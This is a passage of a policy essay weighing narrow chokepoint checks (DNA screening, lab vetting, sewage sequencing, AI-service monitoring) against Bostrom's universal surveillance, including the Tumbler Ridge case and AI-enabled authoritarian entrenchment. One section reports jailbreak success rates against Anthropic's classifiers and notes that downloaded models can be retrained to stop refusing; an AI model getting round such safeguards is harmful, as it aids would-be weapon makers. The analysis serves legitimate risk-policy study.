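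That might not persuade suppliers with enough customers elsewhere. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends that the two governments discuss screening in their talks. An attacker who knows about screening will look for a supplier that doesn't do it, so even one such supplier could make screening ineffective. If 95 per cent of suppliers screened, more than 5 per cent of attackers could still avoid it, because they wouldn't be choosing suppliers at random.

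Reporting flagged orders matters because a rejected customer can try another company. If each company misses 3 per cent of dangerous orders, a customer who tries up to ten companies has about a 26 per cent chance of getting an order through. Under the new US policy, verified screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, so that the first rejection can start an investigation.

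Benchtop synthesizers weaken the chokepoint because they let laboratories make their own DNA. Bostrom would restrict who can buy one. The US policy allows purchases, but the machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. In effect, the manufacturers become the chokepoint. This could work while few companies make the machines, but a rule about purchases does not by itself cover machines that laboratories already own.

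### Vetting laboratory staff

Governments can also check the people who work with dangerous organisms. In the United States, anyone who handles the pathogens and toxins on a federal list needs government approval, and the FBI checks applicants against criminal, immigration and other databases. The law excludes fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes, among others.

A check of this kind works only if the checkers can see the person's record. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher who had worked at a US Army laboratory for two decades, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and some of his colleagues disputed the finding. A panel led by a psychiatrist later concluded that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it.

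Attackers are too rare for anyone to measure how many of them vetting misses. At Righetti's rate for biologists, 0.3 attempts a year per million people, a group of 20,000 vetted scientists would produce about one attempt to make an epidemic virus every 170 years. If vetting excluded 5 per cent of harmless applicants and half of the would-be attackers, it would prevent about one attempt every 330 years and turn away about 1,000 harmless scientists for every 20,000 applicants.

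Rejecting these scientists could be reasonable if an attempt might kill millions, since they could work on something else. But vetting does nothing about people who don't need access to such a laboratory, and their number grows as a technology becomes easier to use.

Laboratories can also monitor the work itself, for instance by requiring two people to be present or by keeping an inventory. An inventory is a good safeguard for plutonium, because a missing kilogram leaves a lasting shortfall, but it works less well for microbes, because the stock can regrow after someone takes a sample.

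### Looking for pathogens instead of plotters

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that tens of thousands of skilled people might be able to start a pandemic within a decade. He recommended delaying misuse, partly by screening all DNA orders, and building systems to detect new pathogens and protect people from infection, none of which requires people to wear surveillance cameras.

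For detection, Esvelt relies on untargeted sequencing, in which a laboratory reads the genetic material of everything in a sample instead of testing for a particular microbe. Sewage contains traces of the viruses and bacteria carried by thousands of people, so a laboratory that sequences a city's sewage every few days can look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. A pathogen has to spread exponentially to cause a pandemic, so the software needs no description of it.

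In biology, this largely solves the problem of not having a specified target, and it doesn't reveal anyone's intentions. Sewage from a whole city contains human DNA but doesn't point to any particular person. Samples from a single building would reveal more about individuals, and samples from hospital patients would reveal more still.

During the Covid pandemic, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2022) sequenced San Diego's sewage and detected new variants of the virus up to 14 days before they appeared in patients' samples. That was easier than finding an unknown pathogen, since the researchers knew which virus to look for. In untargeted sequencing, a new virus may account for a tiny share of the genetic material read, so detecting it early means paying to read a great deal of irrelevant material.

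The value of a warning depends on how fast the pathogen spreads. If a virus starts with 100 infections and doubles every three days, it infects about 100,000 people after a month and 100 million after two. Detecting it 14 days earlier lets the response begin when the number of infections is about 25 times smaller. But each further tenfold improvement in sensitivity gains only ten days, which is short compared with the roughly 11 months between the publication of the Covid virus's sequence and the first public vaccinations.

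Esvelt puts as much weight on defence as on detection. He recommends giving all essential workers good respirators and installing ceiling lights that emit short-wavelength ultraviolet, which kills airborne microbes and appears to be harmless to people. Without such defences, an early warning of a fast and lethal virus might do little to prevent disaster. Sequencing is more useful against a pathogen that spreads for months before it makes people seriously ill, because hospitals would not notice it in time.

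Good defences would also relax the requirements for every other check. If detection and defence contained nine releases in ten, the strict limit of 1 missed attacker in 816,000 would loosen to about 1 in 82,000. If they contained 99 in 100, it would loosen to about 1 in 8,200. These figures assume that containment succeeds or fails independently for each release, but if the respirators did not work against a certain virus, they would fail everywhere at once.

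None of this helps against a bomb, which does its damage before anyone can respond.

### Watching requests to AI services

AI companies can monitor their models for users trying to learn how to make a weapon. Typically, one classifier checks the user's request, another checks the model's answer while the model writes it, and either can stop the exchange. Staff can then review the account and close it.

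*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports Anthropic's tests of such a system on 10,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The share of prompts that succeeded fell from 86 per cent without the classifiers to 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the system in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge within a week.

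Developers have since changed their models and safeguards, so these figures show only what one early system could do. A 4.4 per cent success rate would be far too high if each attacker could keep trying, so it matters whether the company notices repeated attempts and closes the account. False alarms are less of a problem because a refusal inconveniences a student for only a minute, so a company can set its classifier to block requests on much weaker evidence than a police force could act on.

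Even a perfect check on AI services would remove only the help that AI gives. Blocking all AI coaching would prevent the increase in amateurs' attempts that Righetti assumes in some of his scenarios, but it would not stop the attempts that amateurs would make without AI, or those of biologists who need no coaching.

The check also works only for models that run on the developer's computers. Once someone downloads a model and runs it on their own machine, the developer can't see requests, block answers or close accounts. The user can retrain the model so it no longer refuses requests, and the developer can't recall the copies. Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, but a user can still give the model relevant documents.

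Barnett and Scher expect that, on the present course, developers will openly release highly capable models, drastically increasing the risk from malicious people. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese developers release more of their models openly and have done worse at keeping them from giving dangerous biological advice. Some tools already can't be monitored through a company's service, since Wittmann and colleagues created their protein variants with open-source software and needed no company's permission.

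Monitoring AI services therefore mostly delays misuse. If freely downloadable models match a dangerous commercial model a year later, monitoring has delayed amateurs by about a year. Governments could use that year to extend DNA screening, which still works when a design comes from a downloaded model, because the design is harmless until somebody makes the molecule.

### When a chokepoint works

A chokepoint works when few providers control something and the attacker has no substitute for it. Weapons-grade uranium meets both conditions. Synthetic DNA meets them less well, because many suppliers in many countries sell it and an attacker may be able to get a microbe from a laboratory's stocks or from nature instead. AI services met both conditions only until downloadable models were good enough to replace them.

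The providers must also be able to tell dangerous customers from ordinary ones, or deal only with people they trust. And the check must be in place before the ingredient becomes widespread. Bostrom's "easy nukes" meet none of these conditions. Metal, glass and batteries have millions of sellers, most households already own all three, and sellers could not tell a bomb-maker's purchase from anyone else's. If people bought ten billion batteries a year and 8,200 attackers each bought one for a bomb, there would be about 1.2 million harmless purchases for every dangerous one.

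The same checks can be ample for one weapon and useless for another:

| Weapon | What an attacker needs | Effect of checks at chokepoints |
|---|---|---|
| Today's nuclear bombs | Kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Strong, because few states can make the material |
| A virus that requires made-to-order DNA | A supplier or a synthesis machine | Strong if every supplier and machine has to screen |
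| A pathogen that anyone could grow from common materials | A recipe and basic equipment | Weak before release, though sequencing could speed up the response |
| "Easy nukes" | Metal, glass and a battery | None |

### How much of the danger these checks cover

Narrow checks seem able to remove most of the present biological risk from individuals and small groups. If universal DNA screening stopped nine in ten of the attempts that now get through, Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would fall from about 0.15 per cent to about 0.015 per cent, or once in roughly 6,700 years. Imperfect screening can do this because making a virus is still difficult and most attackers would fail anyway.

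A much easier technology would change the result. In Bostrom's example of a pathogen that five people could make in a year, the 8,200 attackers assumed earlier could form 1,640 teams. If DNA screening missed 3 per cent of these teams, about 49 would get through. Adding two equally good checks that failed independently would reduce the expected number to about 0.04, leaving a 96 per cent chance that no team succeeds. That is close to the strict standard, and the checks require no surveillance of the general population.

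Three such checks would be hard to find in practice. Vetting would not reach a team working in a garage, and AI companies could not see a team using a downloaded model. Some of the 49 teams would probably have got past DNA screening by finding a careless supplier, and that supplier would be unlikely to do the other checks any better. Still, several moderately good checks on the same attacker are a more realistic goal than one detector that misses only one person in 816,000.

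Nobody knows which Type-1 technologies are possible, so nobody can say what share of them would have a chokepoint. The candidates that specialists discuss most are biological, and for now most of them require materials or services that somebody could check. But Bostrom raises the possibility of a discovery in synthetic biology that lets individuals kill hundreds of millions of people "using readily available materials". Screening would fail against that, just as it would against the glass and batteries needed for "easy nukes".

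Chokepoints can also disappear. Cheaper synthesis machines would spread DNA production across more laboratories, and better design software would make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. The US government took 16 years to move from voluntary guidance to a policy with penalties, and that policy still leaves out private buyers. If a chokepoint lasts only a decade or two, a government moving at that speed could finish building its checks around the time attackers can avoid them.

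A technology must be easy to use to create a Type-1 vulnerability, and an effective chokepoint makes it hard to use. Where narrow checks on materials and services work, they therefore remove the case for universal monitoring. The remaining cases involve everyday ingredients, where a Panopticon's software would also have the most trouble distinguishing an attacker from a hobbyist.

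## From an alarm to an interception in every country

If an attacker needs only everyday ingredients, suppliers can't stop him by refusing an order, so someone has to reach him in person. Even if the alarm is correct, that person must believe it, have the authority to act on it and arrive before the attacker finishes. If one person can use the weapon alone, every country needs people who can do this.

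### How much time an alarm leaves

Bostrom's three questions, about an attack's length, its visibility and its resemblance to permitted behaviour, have to be considered together, because the time available to stop an attack starts when the attacker first does something both visible and unlike permitted behaviour. If a bomb takes a year to build but every step before the last hour looks like a hobby, there is only one hour's warning.

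Suppose the software, the queue for review and the review itself take 20 minutes of that hour. A response unit averaging 60 kilometres an hour then has 40 minutes and can travel 40 kilometres. If the distinctive steps take only the last half-hour, it has ten minutes and can travel 10 kilometres. The Earth has about 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica. Covering it would take about 27,000 bases if units had a range of 40 kilometres, and about 430,000 if they had a range of 10 kilometres. The real numbers would be higher, because roads wind and neighbouring areas overlap.

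Governments could leave empty land without response units, but they would have to cover remote settlements, because the strict standard calculated earlier allows only about 10,000 people worldwide to live beyond a unit's reach.

Questioning the wearer through the tag would settle many false alarms within a minute, but it would also give a real attacker a reason to hurry. An officer who suspected a plot might therefore prefer to send police unannounced. If reviewers cleared 99 per cent of the 820,000 daily false alarms assumed earlier, police would make about 8,200 visits a day. Only about one in 370 would be to a real attacker rather than to someone innocent, such as a hobbyist, but every team would have to arrive ready to overpower someone with a nuclear bomb.

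Travel time hardly matters if a weapon takes months to build and leaves distinctive traces early. The difficulty then is deciding whether to act on ambiguous evidence. OpenAI faced this decision in 2025 about a user who later committed one of the worst school shootings in Canadian history.

### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. The town has 2,700 people and is more than 1,000 kilometres from Vancouver, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Four towns of that size beyond the reach of a response unit would exceed the strict standard.

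OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. She had described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police.

The company's rule was to refer a user to the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it concluded that the account did not meet that threshold. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) gives the company's reasons for being cautious about referrals: an unannounced police visit can be distressing, and reporting users raises privacy concerns.

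How OpenAI reached the decision is in dispute. Families of victims sued the company in April, and 30 people who were at the school sued in September. They allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. No court has ruled on the claims.

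After OpenAI closed her account, she opened a second one, which the company's system for detecting returning banned users did not find. OpenAI discovered it only after the police released her name. Closing the first account therefore left the investigators unable to see the activity of a user they had already identified as a concern.

Other organisations also had information about her. The gaming company Roblox had banned her account over a game that simulated a mass shooting. Police had visited the family's home several times about mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. A single monitoring system could have combined these facts, which is a reasonable argument for one, but someone would still have had to decide what to do about a troubled teenager months before any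 attack.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the attack could have been prevented. The cybersecurity expert Bruno (2026) warns in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* against assuming that one report would certainly have stopped it. He seems right, because the police already knew the household and their earlier visits had not prevented the attack. But a report of violent scenarios could have given them a more specific reason to watch her and keep guns out of the house.

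### What officials asked for and what changed

Two weeks after the shooting, federal ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. Justice minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes itself if they did not come very quickly, The Logic reported. Eby wanted a national minimum threshold for reporting because he did not trust companies to set their own. Canadian privacy law did not require companies to tell the police about troubling behaviour, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

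OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), replied to the ministers on 26 February. She wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may not mention the target, the means or the timing, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She said that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it closed in June. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic checks of the thresholds in the company's software.

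According to the letter, work on the new criteria began "several months ago", but OpenAI did not tell Global News exactly when they took effect. If they took effect before 10 February, reviewing accounts the company had already closed could have led to a referral before the attack. In March, AI minister Evan Solomon asked the company for such a review, covering every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

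By late September, OpenAI was in direct contact with the federal police's cybercrime centre and had begun reviewing past cases, according to a statement from Solomon's office in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. The Canadian AI Safety Institute was examining the company's practices, and Solomon's office said it was too early to call the changes sufficient. British Columbia had sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, was asking for Criminal Code changes that would make AI companies accountable.

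The government's main response is Bill C-34, which was still before Parliament on 29 September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The bill would make chatbot companies reduce the risk of harmful output and adopt procedures for conversations about suicide or violence. Bruno adds that companies would have to publish safety plans and that a new commission would oversee them. Neither account mentions a duty to report dangerous users to the police, which Eby had wanted.

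A reporting duty would have drawbacks. The law professor Geist (2026) argues that making chatbot companies liable for reporting private conversations creates new risks. Bruno thinks reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. But Bruno also thinks the public cannot tell whether a company's safety system works if the company sets its reporting threshold in private. An independent body could set the threshold and audit a sample of the cases just below it. This would open the threshold to scrutiny without sending every case to the police.

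### A threshold for catastrophic weapons

The right threshold depends on how much harm the person could do. Suppose police visit 1,000 people whom a company has reported, one of them would otherwise carry out a shooting that kills eight, and a visit has a one in five chance of preventing it. On average, the visits save 1.6 lives. If that person would instead release a pathogen that kills a million people, the same visits save 200,000. Police could reasonably act on much weaker evidence in the second case, provided they had some evidence of which kind of attack they were facing. Someone who writes that he wants to kill everyone usually hasn't revealed how he would do it.

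Requiring that a danger be "imminent" also causes a problem. The condition makes sense for a shooting, which a person with a gun can carry out within hours. But a team that needs a year to make a pathogen poses no imminent danger for most of that year, and by the time the danger is imminent, the police may have only hours to act. OpenAI kept the word when it loosened its criteria. In April it still described its practice as notifying the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to Bond. For weapons that take a long time to make, a better rule would depend on whether the police would have a later chance to intervene.

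The government would also need to give officers something lawful to do at that early stage. An officer who believes that a man will build a weapon next year may have no grounds to arrest him today. She could question him, watch him more closely or stop him from buying certain equipment. Bostrom mentions restricting purchases as a milder alternative to preventive imprisonment, but it would not work against a weapon made from metal, glass and a battery. In that case, police would have to choose between watching the man indefinitely and locking him up for something he has not done.

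### Countries that refuse

A country that does not monitor its people can undo the protection of all the others. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a country of one million people has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one attacker, and a country of five million has a 99 per cent chance. With a residual of one in 100 million, the country of five million would have a 5 per cent chance, five times the risk the strict standard allows for the whole world. These figures assume attackers stay in their own country. If they can travel, many would move to the country without monitoring.

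Bostrom compares a refusing country to a failed state. The comparison is fair about the danger to others, at least for a pathogen, but the remedies differ. Outsiders can help a failed state by training and paying its police, because its government lacks the capacity to keep order. A state that refuses on principle may have excellent police, honest courts and voters who support the decision. Other states would have to get it to change its policy by offering money or trade, imposing sanctions or using force. Closing its borders might keep bombs in, but could not reliably contain an infection.

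Even if countries agreed to the tags, inspectors would have to check that everyone wore one, including ministers and soldiers, and that officers answered alarms. Some authority would have to be able to punish a government that cheated. Bostrom accepts that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a sufficiently dominant superpower could impose the system in an emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate. He notes that a state with so much power would already amount to a weak form of world government. No state has that much power today, and trying to force the system on one of the nine states with nuclear weapons could start a war that would itself devastate civilization.

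Voluntary agreement would be safer but slow. If each of about 195 countries independently had a 99 per cent chance of joining within ten years, the chance that all of them joined would be only about 14 per cent. In practice their decisions would be linked, since large countries could draw in their neighbours and trading partners. But each government would also know that the others could not be safe without it, so it could hold out for large concessions.

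Bostrom finds little comfort in history. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet together they built 70,000 warheads. He estimates that humanity spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. Decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. He counts the Montreal Protocol as a success. It phased out a limited group of industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, whereas a monitoring treaty would reach into every home.

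### Monitoring citizens does not restrain governments

Even if every country monitored its residents perfectly, governments could still attack one another. The Panopticon is a tool for enforcing a state's laws, and a state that starts a war or builds a biological weapon has usually approved doing so, so it would have no reason to intervene.

Better domestic monitoring could also make such conflicts worse, because it would give states more of the power over their own people that they have used to fight their bloodiest wars. A government that could find every draft evader and strike organiser would have one less reason to avoid a war or end it early.

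Sharing the system between countries would create another danger, because foreign inspectors with access to the feeds could see what soldiers, weapons scientists and missile crews were doing. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack, and some of those weapons survive by being hard to find. Bostrom notes that advances in sensors, data processing, AI and drones already threaten this protection, especially for countries with small arsenals. A government in that position would want to exempt its armed forces, but then some of the people best able to cause a catastrophe would go unmonitored.

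Bostrom also sees a possible benefit, since surveillance could make arms-reduction treaties easier to verify. If inspectors could confirm that a factory was not making warheads, rival states would have less reason to fear a secret buildup. But he thinks it equally plausible that, without reliable ways to settle international disputes, surveillance would increase the danger overall.

### Building before anyone sees the threat

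Bostrom argues for building the system in advance because there might be only hours or days of warning, while construction would take many years, plus the time needed to win political support.

He thinks international agreement could take longer still. Governments have to justify a measure, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and one country may withdraw while another is still deciding. The warning could even come too late for any response if people deny the danger or officials cannot explain it without teaching others how to make the weapon.

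Canada's experience after Tumbler Ridge supports the part about politics. Canada is a single wealthy country whose ministers wanted to act after a shocking event, yet seven months later the main bill had not become law. OpenAI loosened its own rules faster, which suggests that making law caused much more of the delay than changing a procedure did. A treaty on universal surveillance would be far harder to agree on than Bill C-34.

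The main objection to Bostrom's argument is that it would justify building the system against threats nobody has identified. However, the argument seems to need little evidence of such a threat. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths, and the system would cost about $1.15 trillion a year at his illustrative price. If each year there were a 1 in 10,000 chance of a black ball that the system would stop, and that gave too little warning to build it later, the system would save about 120,000 lives a year on average. Each life saved would cost between $9 million and $10 million, which is comparable to what American regulators accept for safety rules. If the system had only a one in ten chance of working, the yearly probability of such a black ball would have to be 1 in 1,000 for the cost per life to stay the same.

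But nobody can measure the probability. If it were 1 in 10,000 a year, there would be a 99% chance of a century passing without a black ball, so a long quiet period would barely count against the case for the system. The same reasoning could support expensive precautions against any disaster that might conceivably kill a billion people. The calculation also leaves out the danger of abuse, which would exist from the first day, even if the state kept the system on standby.

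Bostrom has a partial answer, since he ties the strength of the case to the probability that his hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks the probability is tiny can therefore accept his reasoning and still oppose building the system now. The disagreement is then about that probability, and neither side has good evidence for its estimate.

Governments could also reduce the need to build a surveillance system early by preparing to build one quickly. Billions of people already carry phones with cameras and microphones, and Bostrom expects that convenience may lead societies close to full surveillance even without an emergency. In a crisis, a state might turn phones into crude tags within months. This would not meet the strict standard, because an attacker could leave his phone at home, but it might be enough if the world could survive a few uses of the weapon. Trained response teams and agreements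 on sharing warnings would be worth having anyway, since they also help against ordinary terrorism.

### What better AI would fix

Faster and more accurate software would help most with response time. If it cut the delay before dispatch from 20 minutes to two, a unit with half an hour's warning could travel 28 kilometres instead of 10, and the number of bases needed would fall from about 430,000 to about 55,000. But a two-minute delay leaves almost no time for the human review that the system's accuracy depends on. Someone would have to decide whether to let software send armed police to a house without a person's approval.

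Better AI could also have helped at Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's software missed the second account, and language models are already good at recognizing when anonymous profiles belong to the same person. A more capable model might also have judged more accurately how serious the conversations were. If better software cut the number of harmless people reported for each real attacker from 1,000 to 100, a low threshold for reporting would be easier to justify. People would still have to decide who sets the threshold, what the police may do to someone who has committed no crime, and whether companies must report at all.

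The failures between countries are almost entirely political. Some governments might join if the detector were more accurate, because it would disturb fewer innocent people. Accuracy would matter little to a government that objects to the cameras themselves, and it would not make a government report its own weapons programme. Software does not shorten the negotiations much either, although a finished system could be copied to another country in a day once that country's parliament had agreed.

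## How narrow surveillance can entrench a regime

A government that joined a worldwide monitoring system would learn far more about its own critics than about black balls, because every country has critics and black balls may not exist. Bostrom accepts that stronger tools of social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion. The danger is entrenchment, where a regime becomes so secure that its subjects can no longer remove or reform it. Surveillance much too crude to stop a lone attacker may be enough to entrench a regime, because people who want to change a government have to find one another first.

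### Why a movement is easier to stop than a lone attacker

Suppose 20 people are planning a strike, and monitoring has a one in ten chance of noticing each of them. If those chances are independent, all 20 escape notice about 12 per cent of the time. In a group of 100, everyone would escape notice about once in 38,000 attempts. Such monitoring would be little use against a pathogen that needs only one release, but most movements would struggle to evade it. Members who all took the same precautions would do better than these figures suggest.

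State surveillance used to take a great deal of labour. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, report that the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had around 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informers in the 1980s. Together they made up about 1.3 per cent of the population, which would be 1.3 million people in a country of 100 million. If software in such a country monitored everyone and flagged one person in 1,000 each day for political reasons, about 2,900 officers working five-day weeks could review every alarm, at ten minutes each.

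Once the police know one member of a group, narrow tools can help them find the others. Phone records show whom she calls, face recognition identifies the people who come to her meetings, and contact-mapping software shows who connects one group to another.

The police don't have to arrest everyone to stop a riot. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people who would each join a riot once a certain number of others had joined. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the second person is missing, the first riots alone. Removing one person is less likely to stop a real crowd, because several people may be equally ready to join, but the example shows why a few well-chosen arrests can achieve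 more than many random ones.

Self-censorship can have the same effect without any arrests. If everyone in Granovetter's crowd waits for one more person to join than before, because cameras will record who came first, nobody starts. Bostrom expects that people who believe everything is "on the record" might become more guarded and conventional, and that those with unpopular beliefs could no longer rely on anonymity. When people keep their opinions to themselves, they also stop learning how many others agree, so a discontented majority might never find out that it is a majority.

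A government that can identify its opponents also has less reason to keep everyone else content. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu found that digital surveillance in Chinese counties increased public security spending and arrests of political activists but reduced the provision of public goods. He argues that rulers have to win general goodwill when they don't know who opposes them, and that surveillance lets them target their opponents instead.

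None of these steps requires software that understands politics or can plan. The regime does need some accuracy, because people have little reason to stay quiet if the software flags loyal citizens as often as dissidents. But it can tolerate errors that would make a system for preventing mass destruction fail, because if it misses an organiser this month, it can usually catch her next month.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

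In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues provide the best evidence that narrow AI reduces unrest. They studied whether unrest leads Chinese authorities to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They used a database of world news reports to identify 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

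Local police bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest led to an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Showing that facial recognition works is harder. Police buy it where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues therefore used a statistical method to select the weather conditions, and the combinations of local weather with unrest elsewhere in China that day, that best predicted local unrest. They then checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest in prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, whose police already had more facial recognition.

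An additional standard deviation of facial recognition reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought more cameras, but cameras alone had no such effect. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, did not clearly reduce unrest either. This suggests that the reduction came from police use of the technology, and not simply from better government in the places that bought it.

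The estimate for facial recognition alone is fairly imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the test it barely meets a lenient standard of statistical significance. The study also counts local incidents that reached the news, which are weak direct evidence of whether the government would survive a national crisis. It relies on unrest that the weather can prevent or encourage, and people angry enough to protest in a thunderstorm might be harder to deter.

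The purchases also help improve the technology. Within two years of winning their first public security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became three times as likely to start exporting, although exports were rare, with 176 deals among 7,837 companies. Beraja and colleagues define "AI-tocracy" as a stable cycle in which AI strengthens an autocracy and the autocracy's demand produces better AI. They warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

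### What informers did to East Germany

East Germany had one of the densest surveillance networks in history, and almost none of it relied on computers. Its experience is useful evidence of how decades of constant monitoring affect people.

East Germany was highly centralised, but the Stasi's district offices chose their own methods. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border therefore had similar laws and economic policies but different numbers of informers. Lichter and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effects of surveillance. The share of people working as active informers ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent across counties. The researchers used a long-running household survey to follow East Germans, grouped by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

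People from more heavily monitored counties trusted strangers less, even in surveys from 2003 and 2008. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote. Increasing the number of informers by about a third of the average level lowered monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

The Stasi relied on quiet methods more than open violence. Critics might lose a promotion or a university place, and their relatives often got into trouble too. Officers also tried to ruin people's reputations by spreading distorted stories that contained enough truth to be believable. Most East Germans knew about the informers, so they had reason to suspect that a friend's invitation to discuss politics was a trap.

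Cameras might not damage friendships the way informers do. A microphone around everyone's neck would make private conversation dangerous, but nobody would have to wonder which friend was reporting it. So the study's figures for trust and income may not apply to automated surveillance. But they show that an informer network that lasted about 40 years can make people less willing to cooperate for more than a decade after it disappears.

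The East German regime fell even though the Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces nearby did not attack them. The Wall opened a month later, and by the end of the year protesters were occupying Stasi offices. The Soviet Union, which had sent tanks against an uprising in 1953, did not do so in 1989. Once the crowds were large enough, the regime could not stop them with surveillance alone and needed people who were willing to shoot.

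### How much of the work people still do

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that outsiders overrate the role of technology in China's surveillance. He says the Communist Party rebuilt its surveillance system after the protests of 1989, long before facial recognition worked well, and that the system's main strength is its organised network of people. Police keep lists of people they want to watch and visit them at home. Neighbourhood committees, employers and universities report what they notice. Pei estimates from local records that around 1 per cent of the population may serve as informants, which is close to the Stasi's share. A dictator elsewhere could buy the cameras but would find it much harder to copy the party's presence in workplaces and apartment blocks.

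This is consistent with the weather study, in which Beraja and colleagues found that cameras alone did not suppress unrest. In the year after police bought facial recognition, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. The software seems to replace some patrols while creating work for people who interpret its results.

Pei's argument is stronger for today's systems than for Bostrom's tags. Facial recognition can show that two people had dinner together, but not what they said, which an informant can report. A tag would record the conversation, and software could transcribe it and search it for forbidden subjects. This would replace much of the informant's work, including in countries whose rulers have no party organisation comparable to China's, though someone would still have to decide what to do about the conversation.

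### Watching protesters in democracies

Elected governments are buying similar tools, and they usually have a reasonable explanation for each one. London's police point to the wanted people they have arrested. In the United States, immigration officials say they need to find people who have no right to stay, and the State Department says it wants to remove foreigners who support terrorist groups. A presidential memorandum of September 2025 ordered investigations of activists, donors and civil society organisations to counter domestic terrorism and organised political violence.

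Critics fear that the same tools will be used on peaceful opponents. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, Epstein (2026) describes software that the data company Palantir supplies to the immigration agency ICE. It maps possible deportation targets, opens a file on each person and rates how likely their address is to be current. He also says that companies such as Palantir and Babel Street use machine learning to pick out "suspicious activity", which can include criticism of the administration. In his view, automation removes the limits that staff numbers once placed on the government.

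Epstein works for the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against these programmes. He grants that some of the tools have valid police uses if properly limited. His phrase "digital police state" overstates the case, since groups like his can still publish, sue the government and lobby legislators. The Massachusetts Senate has also passed the data privacy bill he supports. But if officials did misuse the tools, these groups would be among the likely targets.

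Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines how officials could stop a protest before it began. Federal agencies match public social media posts with legally bought commercial data to identify the organisers. Hundreds of AI-run accounts, posing as local residents, join private chat groups to learn when and where people will meet. When the protest begins, face recognition and location tracking alert the police as soon as particular people cross a police line. Ball says all the technology for this already exists, and only policy and budgets prevent its use.

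The fake accounts would need general-purpose models, since a face-matching program cannot be used to win a stranger's trust. Without such models, officials would have to rely on human infiltrators to read private messages, as the Stasi did. But they could still identify organisers who posted publicly and recognise people in the street, so the scenario's narrow tools alone would make protest riskier.

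Ball's scenario is hypothetical, and his account of earlier surveillance suggests why past fears did not come true. He was one of the journalists who reported on Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had spent billions of dollars collecting far more data than it could analyse, and the best success it could show Congress was finding a single $8,500 donation to the Somali armed group al-Shabab. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that people still have their liberal rights only through "the good fortune of incompetence".

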